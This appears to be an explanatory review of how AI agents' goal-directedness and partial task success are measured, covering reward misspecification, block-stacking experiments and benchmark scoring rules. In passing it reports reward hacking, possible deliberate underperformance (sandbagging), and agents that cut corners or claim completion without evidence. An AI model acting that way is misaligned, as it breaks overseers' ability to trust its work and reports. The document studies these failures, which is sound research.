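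A different measure of value satisfies both conditions. Suppose the site divides 100 units of staff time between revenue and well-being. The model's attributes are the base-10 logarithms of the two amounts, and the true value is their sum. An even split gives a value of about 3.4, a split of 99 to 1 gives 2, and a split of 99.99 to 0.01 gives 0. Every further hundredfold cut in the time for well-being lowers the value by another 2.

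Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies and a combination of them:

- **Limiting side effects.** If the agent keeps every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. In the first example, an agent that started with revenue at 2.8 and well-being at 6 could raise revenue to 8. But an agent that started with well-being at 9.6 could do nothing, because all the resources were already in use.
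- **Updating the reward.** The user regularly checks the results and rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the first example, that is revenue until both attributes reach 7.07, when the user should stop the agent.
- **Doing both.** At each check, the user rewards only the attributes that add the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the agent holds the rest constant. Resources then move to where they are worth more, and the process converges on the best possible result.

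The remedies require further assumptions. Updating the reward works only if the agent allows it, doesn't waste resources, and changes the world slowly compared with how often the user checks. If the agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. Limiting side effects is also hard when nobody has a full list of what to protect.

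### Is a near match good enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a system whose objective nearly matches the intended one would produce nearly all of the intended value. The experiments include examples of both outcomes. Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent still gathered apples, though fewer, while the agent that followed a misleading partner did worse than one that did nothing.

There is a simple argument that a near match is enough. Let U(x) be the true value of an outcome x and V(x) the value that the system's objective gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the system chooses the outcome v that maximises V, and the best outcome is u, then

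U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

With an error of at most 0.05, the system loses at most 0.1.

But the match has to hold for every outcome the system can bring about. In Wahi's first example of a faulty reward, discussed above, the proxy's error averaged about 0.05 on the reference model's outputs but was 0.90 on the very rare output that full optimisation selected. So a close match on average, or on the training data, doesn't support the argument.

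If the objective omits an attribute entirely, the loss depends on how the attributes combine. Suppose ten attributes each range from 0 to 1, and the system achieves nine of them fully:

| How the attributes combine | Value if the tenth is at 0.5 | Value if the tenth is at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms (best possible value 0) | −0.30 | No lower limit |

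Nine tenths of the attributes give nine tenths of the value if the attributes add up, have similar weights, and cannot fall very far. Correctly entered invoices, for example, are useful one by one. But one omission can ruin everything if the attributes depend on one another, as in a product, or if the missing one can get arbitrarily bad. A payment with the right amount and the wrong account number is worth nothing.

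Suppose the learned and intended objectives favour the same action in 99% of the steps of a long job, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent, only about 37% of 100-step runs succeed. If each step instead added the same value separately, the system would still deliver 99% of the total value on average.

Marklund and colleagues reach a pessimistic conclusion without assuming unlimited losses, since true value in their model lies between −1 and 1. Their argument depends on how many outcomes a capable agent can choose from. An untrained robot will probably fall over and do no harm, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to achieve it. The objective has to rank a huge number of outcomes correctly, because any single good outcome the designer specifies will probably be out of reach. Such a ranking takes more information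 than a designer can supply. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix a flaw once they find it, but they doubt that anyone could find all the flaws in advance. Their proof depends on the independence assumption described earlier, which would be less plausible for a system that generalises well from human judgements.

How hard the system pursues its objective also matters. In the comments on the 2021 essay, Halberstadt suggested that mismatched goals may stay weak, because a strong one would have hurt performance in training. Most people like sex, for instance, but wouldn't take over the world to get more of it. The commenter JBlack replied that some people do try to take over the world, and that they fail mainly because no human is much more capable than the rest. On that view, a weak goal is harmless only while the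 system has limited power.

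## Does a system fall short because it cannot do better or because it does not try?

The agent in the running example never opened its tenth invoice. It may have lost track of the list, or it may have been able to process all ten and stopped early. The score is the same either way, but the company would need a more capable model in the first case and different instructions or training in the second. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. "Trying" here means that a system uses its capabilities toward a given goal, and doesn't imply feelings or willpower.

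### Pursuing a goal badly

In *Focus*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adamShimi (2020) argues against judging whether a system pursues a goal by whether it achieves it. The essay's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo usually wins, so it makes sense to describe it as aiming to win. It would lose consistently to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it would still be playing to win.

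The essay proposes a measure called focus, which compares a system with everything that training on the goal could produce:

1. Define a reward of 1 in every state that counts as reaching the goal and 0 in every other state.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with this reward, including those from early in training.
3. Measure the distance between the system's policy and this set, for instance by counting the situations in which they choose different actions.
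4. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

A beginner at Go can have high focus because the beginner's moves resemble those of a half-trained program.

It is hard to decide which policies belong in the set. If training can start from any policy and stop immediately, the set contains every policy, and every system counts as perfectly focused on every goal. The essay suggests requiring a minimum amount of training, but adamShimi gave up the proposed minimum in the comments without finding a replacement. Rohin Shah also commented that a system can score low on focus because it lacks knowledge rather than interest in the goal. For example, someone who wants sweet food might bite into an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A policy trained thoroughly in that environment would avoid the fruit, so the bite lowers the person's measured focus on sweet food.

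A commenter called xuan suggested separating competence from effort by modelling an agent as a planner that searches for a good plan. Competence is how well it searches, and effort is how much computation it uses. A skilled planner that stops too soon can miss the right answer, which a poor planner may find by searching for longer.

### Predicting actions from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. A computer can calculate MEG, at least for small problems.

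A goal alone doesn't predict how competently a system will pursue it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average score that is possible on the task. For each one, they find the policy that earns that score and is otherwise as random as possible. Then they pick whichever of these policies, written p below, best predicts what the system does:

MEG = max over p of the average of Σ [log p(action) − log(1/number of possible actions)]

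The sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over the situations and actions that its own behaviour produces.

In one example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG, the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

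A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The levels of performance that MacDermott and colleagues consider include the lowest possible one, and the policy that performs at that level predicts this mouse perfectly. They defend the result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and a mouse is very unlikely to avoid cheese that reliably by accident. They suggest adding a minus sign to the score whenever a policy does worse than random action, for anyone who would rather call such a mouse negatively goal-directed.

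MEG depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues calculated it for agents that moved optimally through a small grid, and found that it fell as the target area grew. Many policies hit an easy target anyway, so hitting it is weaker evidence of pursuit.

MEG can't distinguish lack of ability from lack of effort. One mouse might have a poor sense of smell and misjudge the direction of the cheese one time in five. Another might always know where the cheese is but wander off one time in five. Both score 0.19. Telling them apart requires separately measuring how well each can smell.

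### Actual performance against full use

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* includes such a measurement. Its formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the system's average return (its total reward on a task), R₀ is the average return from random actions, and R_c is the best average return possible for a system with the same capabilities.

Suppose random actions earn 15 points, full use of the system's capabilities would earn 20, and the system earns 18. Its goal-directedness is (18 − 15)/(20 − 15) = 0.6. A weaker system that could earn at most 18, and does, has a goal-directedness of 1. Both systems have the same regret because they have the same score, and regret does not account for differences in ability. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated the system's capabilities.

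The researchers estimated R_c by splitting larger tasks into parts and testing each part separately. All the tasks involved three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

| Task | What the model has to do | What the researchers test separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
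| Plan and execute | Choose the arrangement and also build it | The same three skills, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All five skills |

The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error. In the two tasks that involve building equal towers, each action also has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status update has a 20% chance of containing an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

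A simulation then combines the separate results. For information gathering, it takes the true heights from one of the model's runs and adds errors drawn from the model's own height-estimation tests. For example, if the true heights are 9.0, 8.4 and 8.0 cm and the errors are +0.1, −0.3 and +0.3, the estimates are 9.1, 8.1 and 8.3. The simulated model therefore stacks the first and third blocks, which makes a tower of 17.0 cm when the tallest possible was 17.4 cm. R_c is the average over 10,000 such simulations. It allows for the model's imperfect measuring, but is calculated as if the model measures as carefully as it did when measuring was the whole task.

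### What the block experiments found

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on information gathering and the combined task were small enough to be due to chance.

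The clearest sign of unused capability was that every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead with a poor arrangement. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

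In one version of the information-gathering task, the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", and in another they told it that its answer didn't matter. The first message raised performance a little and the second lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even the encouraged model stayed far below its estimated full capability.

These differences are small in centimetres. If the heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, a random two-block tower averages 15 cm. The best one averages 17.5 cm with five blocks to choose from and 16.25 cm with three. A slight error in estimating R_c can therefore change the ratio considerably, particularly with three blocks.

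*GDM paper*, a short online commentary, objects that the test could not show whether later models are more goal-directed because it was already mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring above 95%. The commentary also suggests that unexpectedly low goal-directedness could be a warning sign that a system is underperforming deliberately.

### Is combining skills a skill of its own?

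The same method could work for the invoices. Suppose the agent correctly enters 98% of invoices when it gets them one at a time. If it used that ability fully, it would enter 9.8 out of ten correctly on average. It entered eight correctly, and random actions would enter none, so its goal-directedness on this part of the job is 8/9.8, or about 0.82.

But this calculation assumes that handling ten invoices requires no skill that handling one doesn't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, finds that being able to do the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. Agents can satisfy most of the constraints on a travel plan and still rarely produce a plan that satisfies them all. They are also poor at noticing and undoing early mistakes. An agent that leaves out the tenth invoice may therefore lack a skill, such as keeping track of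 a list, that no single-invoice test measures.

The block researchers anticipated part of this problem. A long conversation might have made the models worse at measuring, for example, so the researchers guided the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, so length was not the main cause of their shortfall. But the researchers also told the models what to do next, so the models may have fallen short on the whole task either because they didn't try hard enough or because they had trouble organising the work. Lack of effort is more likely, since the logs show that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed. On the three tasks that involved equal towers, however, they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the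 best.

The method also assumes that models use their abilities more fully on small tasks than on large ones. If a model falls short of its ability in the separate tests too, R_c comes out too low and the model looks more goal-directed than it is. In the earlier example, an R_c of 18.5 instead of the true 20 would raise the score from 0.6 to 3/3.5, or about 0.86.

A system may score low because it is also serving a goal other than the one in its instructions, and the score alone doesn't show this. For example, developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish promptly, and both work against taking dozens of measurements. More persistence isn't always better, though. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, where more means a better chance of success, from propensities, which may help only within an ideal band. An agent building a tower, for instance,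 needs to measure each block more than once but stop measuring in time to build.

### Acting on a mistaken picture

A system can also use its abilities fully and still choose badly because it has the facts wrong. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for this inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, move step by step to a goal square on text grids that ranged from open floors to mazes. The model could see the whole grid. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids.

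The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, but recovered the walls less well. The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes would have been correct moves on the reconstructed grid. For example, if the goal is directly to the right but the model represents it as directly above, moving up is a mistake on the real grid but correct on the reconstructed one. On average, 57.9% of the mistakes were correct moves on the reconstructed grid.

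Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Their estimate of that share is probably too high, because there are only four possible moves and some mistakes would match the reconstructed grid by chance. Overall, the reconstructed grid predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real one, at 82.5% compared with about 87%. The model also may not use the information that the probe reads. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once.

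In another of their tests, the model seemed distracted. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The agent in the previous section similarly collected more keys than it could use. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without the door, so the detours reflect neither inability nor lack of effort. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

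### Newer agents

The evidence on more recent models is less controlled but includes similar cases of unused capability. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to be near the limit of its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), even when it had plenty of room left. A reminder at the start of the prompt was not enough to prevent this, so Cognition added another at the end.

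Anthropic, which develops the model, had the same problem on long tasks. Starting a fresh agent with notes from the previous one solved it, but summarising the earlier conversation did not. The model was unchanged, so it had been capable of more than it delivered. But a fresh agent also has less text to keep track of, so the improvement may not come from effort alone.

Individual failures are often ambiguous. *InnovatorBench* (2025), which tests agents on AI research, describes an agent that had about 21 hours left and a training run that needed about 10. The agent stopped the run to look for a faster method and got a worse result. *InnovatorBench* calls this impatience, but it could equally be poor judgement about the faster method. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro Preview on long interactive tasks. In 38 of them, the model settled early on a poor strategy without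 systematically testing alternatives. In 27, it failed to use information it had already gathered, which looks more like a limit on memory. Many runs had more than one problem, so they can't be sorted neatly into "could not" and "did not try".

Many current models have an effort setting, and raising it may show that a model can solve a task it previously failed. But the amount of computation a model uses is a poor measure of how hard it is pursuing its goal. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that the setting works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that adapts to the difficulty of the task. Agents on high effort used far more text even on tasks that every setting solved. Turning reasoning off sometimes made a run the most expensive, because the agent read so much more input. A comparison between a whole task and its parts also needs to use the same setting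 throughout, or any difference in results may come from the setting.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

All these measures require someone to specify the goal, and some researchers argue that this choice determines the answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C". Any behaviour fits a reward of zero for everything, since no action could do better. Deciding which goals are meaningful requires a principle beyond the behaviour itself, such as preferring simple explanations.

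Abel and colleagues add that an observer also has to decide where the system ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to stop early on long jobs, but the system made up of the model and software that restarted it did not. Whether "the agent" used its capabilities depends on whether the observer counts that software as part of the agent. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

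*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the related problem of how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, a move in the wrong direction could be a bluff or a sign of a poor sense of smell. The two researchers doubt that looking inside a system will settle such questions. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against methods like that of Arghal and colleagues, who read a model's activity while it worked on a known task and recovered roughly where the goal was. But they had assigned that goal themselves, and locating a known goal is easier than discovering an unknown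 one.

The best reply to the objection is that the measures are explicitly relative to a stated goal. MEG is calculated for a particular goal or set of candidate goals, and the block experiments cover only the goal in the prompt. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame can measure the same speed. The thermostat's goal fits so well because the observer chose it after seeing the behaviour, whereas the researchers in the block experiments fixed the goal beforehand. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* allows the use of such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

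This reply supports statements such as "this model made 60% use of its measured abilities on this task", but it doesn't establish that goal-directedness is a general trait of the model. The main evidence for a general trait is that the eight models ranked in roughly the same order on all four block tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it collapsed. All of these tests involved stacking blocks, and the researchers say that establishing a general trait would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

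## How is a partly finished task scored?

The measures of effort in the previous section all start from a score, such as the height of a tower. The invoice job has no natural score, so someone has to design one. The agent in the running example gets anywhere from 0 to 0.89 for the same work, depending on the design.

### From a job to a number

The designer starts by listing the success criteria. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a backpack for under $75. At least three people worked on each task and had to agree at every step. They wrote down what the user asked for and what the user would reasonably expect without asking. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice on preparing for cold weather. The tasks have 7.6 criteria on average. Each criterion describes a condition rather than a particular answer,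 so two agents can recommend different backpacks and both succeed.

Gill and colleagues estimate that each task in KNOWS, their benchmark of office tasks, took 9 to 18 hours of expert time, including the program that grades it. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, save time by having a language model write the scoring checklist under fixed rules. Every item must quote the task's instructions word for word. The model writes the list without seeing any agent's attempt, so it can't fit the items to what an agent did.

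Next, the designer decides how much weight each criterion gets and which criteria are mandatory. A grader, which may be ordinary code, a person or a language model, then checks each criterion. Graders make mistakes, and even a perfect grader produces only a list of passes and failures, which the designer still has to combine into a score.

Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, use the two most common formulas. If check i has weight wᵢ and the agent's score on it is sᵢ, between 0 and 1, then

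Partial credit = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Full pass = 1 if the agent passes every required check, and 0 otherwise

A mandatory criterion adds an exception to the partial-credit formula: if the agent fails it, the score is zero whatever else the agent did.

The two formulas can rank agents differently. Lai and colleagues tested seven models on 362 command-line tasks involving calendars, emails and task lists. GPT-5.3-Codex earned the most partial credit (0.82) but came fourth on full passes (40.6%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the most full passes (45.3%) but came fifth on partial credit (0.79). The difference was greatest on tasks that required repairing an existing faulty setup. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex both earned 0.68 in partial credit on these tasks, but o3 fully passed 33.7% of them and GPT-5.3-Codex 13.0%.

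### The invoice job under six rules

The invoice job has eleven checkpoints, one for each of the ten invoices and one for the report. Each invoice has three checks and the report has six, for a total of 36. The agent passed 29 checks: all 24 on the eight invoices it processed correctly, two on the ninth, none on the tenth and three on the report.

Gill and colleagues calculate four scores for each task and list them from strictest to loosest. Let C be the number of checkpoints, Sⱼ the number of checks in checkpoint j, and kⱼ the number of those checks the agent passed.

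- **Success rate:** 1 if Σkⱼ = ΣSⱼ, and 0 otherwise.
- **Average successful checkpoints:** the number of checkpoints with kⱼ = Sⱼ, divided by C.
- **Average checkpoint fraction:** (1/C) Σ(kⱼ/Sⱼ).
- **Step fraction:** Σkⱼ / ΣSⱼ.

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, halves the credit for incomplete work:

Score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the job is complete, 0 otherwise)

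The table applies all of these to the invoice job, along with a rule that makes every payment amount mandatory.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 29 of 36 checks, so not complete | 0 |
| Average successful checkpoints | 8/11 | 0.73 |
| Average checkpoint fraction | (8 + 2/3 + 0 + 3/6)/11 | 0.83 |
| Step fraction | 29/36 | 0.81 |
| Half credit for incomplete work | 0.5 × 29/36 | 0.40 |
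| Mandatory payment amounts | Wrong amount on the ninth invoice | 0 |

Under the half-credit rule, an agent that passes 35 of the 36 checks scores 0.49, and one that passes all 36 scores 1. This gap is sensible if someone would have to recheck the whole job to find the error, but too large if the error is obvious and takes a minute to fix.

The step fraction is supposed to be the loosest of the four KNOWS scores, but here it is slightly lower than the average checkpoint fraction. The report is one of eleven checkpoints but has six of the 36 checks, so it makes up 9% of the average checkpoint fraction and 17% of the step fraction. The agent did badly on the report, which lowers the step fraction more. On one slide deck that Gill and colleagues discuss, the step fraction was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.54 for the average checkpoint fraction. The only fixed relationships are that the success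 rate can't exceed any of the other scores, and that the average of successful checkpoints can't exceed the average checkpoint fraction.

### How finely to divide the work

The choice between scoring whole checkpoints and single checks can change which agent looks better. In the KNOWS tests, GPT-5.5 worked from a text description of the screen and completed 20.6% of checkpoints, while Claude Opus 4.7, which also received screenshots, completed 16.7%. But Opus left more checkpoints partly done, and it was slightly ahead on the average checkpoint fraction (42.5% to 41.9%) and the step fraction (39.1% to 38.0%). These last two differences are only about one percentage point, so it is safer to call the agents level on those scores.

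The reversal is larger in He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*. One of their tasks is to plan a group trip in which travellers join one at a time. Each new traveller is a subtask that requires an itinerary with 30 slots, and some slots depend on other people's plans. For example, one traveller may want dinner with Rebecca on the second day, and another may want a hotel with a better rating than hers. He and colleagues use two scores:

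Progress = subtasks passed / all subtasks

Soft progress = average over subtasks of (constraints satisfied / all constraints)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest progress score, 0.06, compared with 0.01 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini had the highest soft progress score, 0.62, compared with 0.44 for Claude. He and colleagues added the soft score because every system's progress score was close to zero, which made the systems almost impossible to compare. But a plan that satisfies 62% of the constraints may still leave several travellers at the wrong restaurant. The soft score is better for detecting differences between weak agents, while the progress score is closer to what the travellers wanted.

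### Choosing the weights

A designer who counts every check equally has still chosen weights. In the step fraction for the invoice job, the invoices together count five times as much as the report, because they have 30 checks and the report has six. In the average checkpoint fraction they count ten times as much, and neither ratio reflects anyone's view of how important the report is.

PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate AI research papers, arranges its criteria in a weighted tree. Each branch ends in narrow checks that an agent either passes or fails. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and these averages combine into a single score for the whole paper. The designer can therefore decide how much an experiment counts, regardless of how many checks it needs.

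Suppose the company gives the invoices a weight of 3 and the report a weight of 1. The average fraction of checks passed per invoice is (8 + 2/3)/10 = 0.867, and the report's score is 0.5. The total is

0.75 × 0.867 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.775

With equal weights, it would be 0.68. Adding checks to the report would make its score more detailed without making the report more important.

In KNOWS, only about 14% of the 2,716 checks cover where elements sit on the page or what images show, so a slide deck can look terrible and still pass most of its checks. Gill and colleagues called the deck with a step fraction of 0.59 "a visual mess".

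Letier and van Lamsweerde objected that nobody can check whether the weights given to goals are correct, and the same objection applies to explicit scoring weights such as 3 to 1. To address this, *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, calculates both an unweighted score and one weighted by severity from the same list of items. If both scores produce the same ranking, readers don't need to agree on the weights.

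### Mandatory criteria

Weights alone can't represent a failure that no other success makes up for. Sending money without permission is unacceptable in a bank transfer task, however little weight that criterion has. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) therefore makes some criteria mandatory. The benchmark has 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In 25, the agent gets a single assignment, and its score is the weighted fraction of criteria it passes. In the other 25, it works with a simulated employee who answers questions and changes instructions, and its score is the average of two fractions, one for exact checks of what it did and one for the weighted criteria. In both settings, failing a mandatory requirement reduces the score to zero.

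Each of four models made eight attempts at every task. These are the results for the single assignments, with 200 attempts per model:

| Model | Mean score | Zero | Partial | Full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 71 | 19 | 110 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 95 | 28 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 112 | 4 | 84 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 121 | 11 | 68 |

Gemini had fewer full passes than Opus but a higher mean score, because it earned partial credit on 28 attempts and Opus on only four. In the tasks with a simulated employee, Gemini came second on mean score but tied for last on full passes. The margins of error are too wide to show whether Gemini or Opus was better on either measure.

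The partial scores are also unusually high. Subtracting the full passes from each model's total leaves an average of about 0.9 for its partly successful attempts. The average is high because the main decision and the required actions are both mandatory in the single assignments and together are worth 50–60% of the score. An attempt therefore scores either zero or at least 0.5. Of the 800 attempts, 173 reached the right decision but scored zero because they did not complete the required actions.

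Under mandatory criteria, very different failures get the same score. In one task, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. In another, Sol's payments were $20.47 below the approved amount. All of these attempts scored zero. A bank may well want exact amounts, but someone comparing the two models would want to know which error each one made. Rupawalla therefore keeps the result for every criterion, since the zeros alone would be no more informative than pass/fail scoring.

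### Pass marks

A designer can also give partial scores and then set a pass mark. Huang, Wang and colleagues divide each EverydayBench task into components and score each from 1 to 5. For each component, they describe what earns a 1 (missing or mostly unsatisfied), a 3 (partly fulfilled) and a 5 (fully satisfactory). The task score is a weighted average of the component scores, and an agent passes if it gets at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every component.

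Suppose a task has four equally weighted components and a 5 on all of them counts as 100%. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 average 4.25, which is exactly 85%, so the agent passes. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 also average 4.25, but the agent fails because the 2 is below the minimum for a component. The minimum prevents three excellent scores from making up for a very bad one, but an agent can still pass without perfect scores. Under this rule, 32.3% of 1,771 runs passed.

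In EverydayBench, an answer can fail a single check and still pass. The grader considers the results of the exact checks and of the comparisons with cited web pages when scoring the components. Huang, Wang and colleagues explain that one bad result, such as a cited page that won't load, may hardly matter to the user. However, an answer in the wrong format gets 0 on every component.

A high overall pass mark is less safe when individual parts have no minimum. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks in healthcare and finance, gives its criteria equal weight. Its main measure counts only attempts that meet every criterion, but it also reports how many attempts reach 95%. An attempt at a healthcare task can reach 95% while missing between one and six criteria, depending on how many the task has, and one of those missed may be decisive. In one task, an agent can find a $25.7 million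 overstatement but be willing to lift its hold under the wrong condition. It fails only the criterion about lifting the hold, so it still passes at 95%.

PaperBench has no pass mark. *AgentTime* (2026) uses PaperBench and several other benchmarks to test whether agents can control their own running time. It does not add a pass mark, because anyone choosing one now would already know the grades. A pass mark is more convincing when the designer sets it before seeing any results, especially if several agents score close to it.

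### Steps that depend on one another

Adding up checks is simplest when each one can pass or fail on its own, but many jobs have steps that an agent can reach only by completing earlier ones. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark built from hacking exercises in which a player breaks into a practice computer and looks for a hidden piece of text. DeepRed divides each exercise into ordered milestones, such as identifying a service, recovering a password and gaining administrator access. An agent's score is the number of milestones it reaches, with no partial credit within a milestone.

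Partial credit was needed because no agent found the final text in any of the ten exercises in preliminary tests, so pass/fail scoring would have given every model zero. With partial credit for milestones, the ten models' average scores ranged from 5% to 35%. Most were from 2025, and current models are much stronger.

Since each exercise has only one solution path, the score indicates roughly where the agent stopped. An agent that reaches six milestones out of ten has usually reached the first six, whereas an agent that enters six invoices out of ten could have entered any six. The score doesn't measure how hard the remaining milestones are. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps of runs that could last 60, and then tended to get lost. The early milestones are mainly reconnaissance, so an agent at 50% may be much less than halfway to a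 solution.

The milestones come from solutions that people have published online, which can leave out steps or combine several into one. These solutions may also describe only one of several possible routes, so an agent that finds a clever alternative could lose credit. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found no such case, but they recommend a separate list of milestones for each route. They also define milestones by what the agent achieved, not by the tool it used.

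When several checks depend on the same earlier step, one error can count against an agent several times. Gill and colleagues found that Comet, the best-performing agent in their tests, failed one type of file-structure check 124 times. Of these failures, 84 came from a single seed task, in which Comet made a slide deck without the requested structure.

The invoice report has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the agent had entered the tenth invoice correctly, its typing error on the ninth would still have made three checks fail: the amount, the supplier's total and the grand total. Mathematics teachers often give credit for correct work based on an earlier wrong answer. The company could likewise check whether the report matches the accounts as the agent left them. It does, so the agent would pass all six checks on the report and score 32/36, or 0.89, instead of 0.81. This is a fairer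 measure of the agent's ability to write reports, but a manager who relies on the grand total would still have the wrong number.

A high success rate doesn't always mean that an agent completed every subtask, because designers of dependent tasks sometimes define success by the last step alone. In He and colleagues' search tasks, each query adds a condition to the previous ones, and the agent succeeds if it answers the final query correctly. One agent, which looked up its notes by keyword, succeeded on 28% of the tasks although its average progress score was only 9%. This would be impossible if success required every subtask. The final query contains the most clues, so an agent may be able to answer it after failing the vaguer ones.

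### Checks that the grader can't decide

Qin and colleagues' method lets the grader abstain. Their grader, a language model, reads the log of an agent's run and labels each item on the checklist "yes", "no" or "abstain". It counts only evidence such as file contents and the output of tools, so an agent that merely announces that it has finished gets no credit. The score is

yes / (yes + no)

Abstentions count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Qin and colleagues separately report the share of items the grader could decide, which they call evidence coverage.

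Suppose the log of the invoice job doesn't show where the agent filed the nine invoices it opened. The grader abstains on those nine checks, leaving 20 passes and seven failures. The score is 20/27, or 0.74, with coverage of 75%. Counting the abstentions as failures would give 20/36, or 0.56. If the agent actually filed all nine correctly, the correct score is 29/36, or 0.81. Leaving out the undecided checks gives the closer score here, but it is still too low because the missing checks were easier than the rest. If the agent had misfiled all nine invoices, the correct score would be 0.56, and 0.74 would be far too high.

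Qin and colleagues tested counting every abstention as a failure. This widened the gap between the average scores of successful and unsuccessful runs from 0.34 to 0.45, but they rejected the approach because a lack of evidence in the log does not show that the agent failed.

The log can also look perfect when the result is wrong. In one run, an agent appeared to satisfy all nine items, but the benchmark's own test rejected the file it had saved. Qin and colleagues therefore add the official result as a tenth item, which lowers this run's score from 9/9 to 9/10 and prevents any failed run from getting a perfect score.

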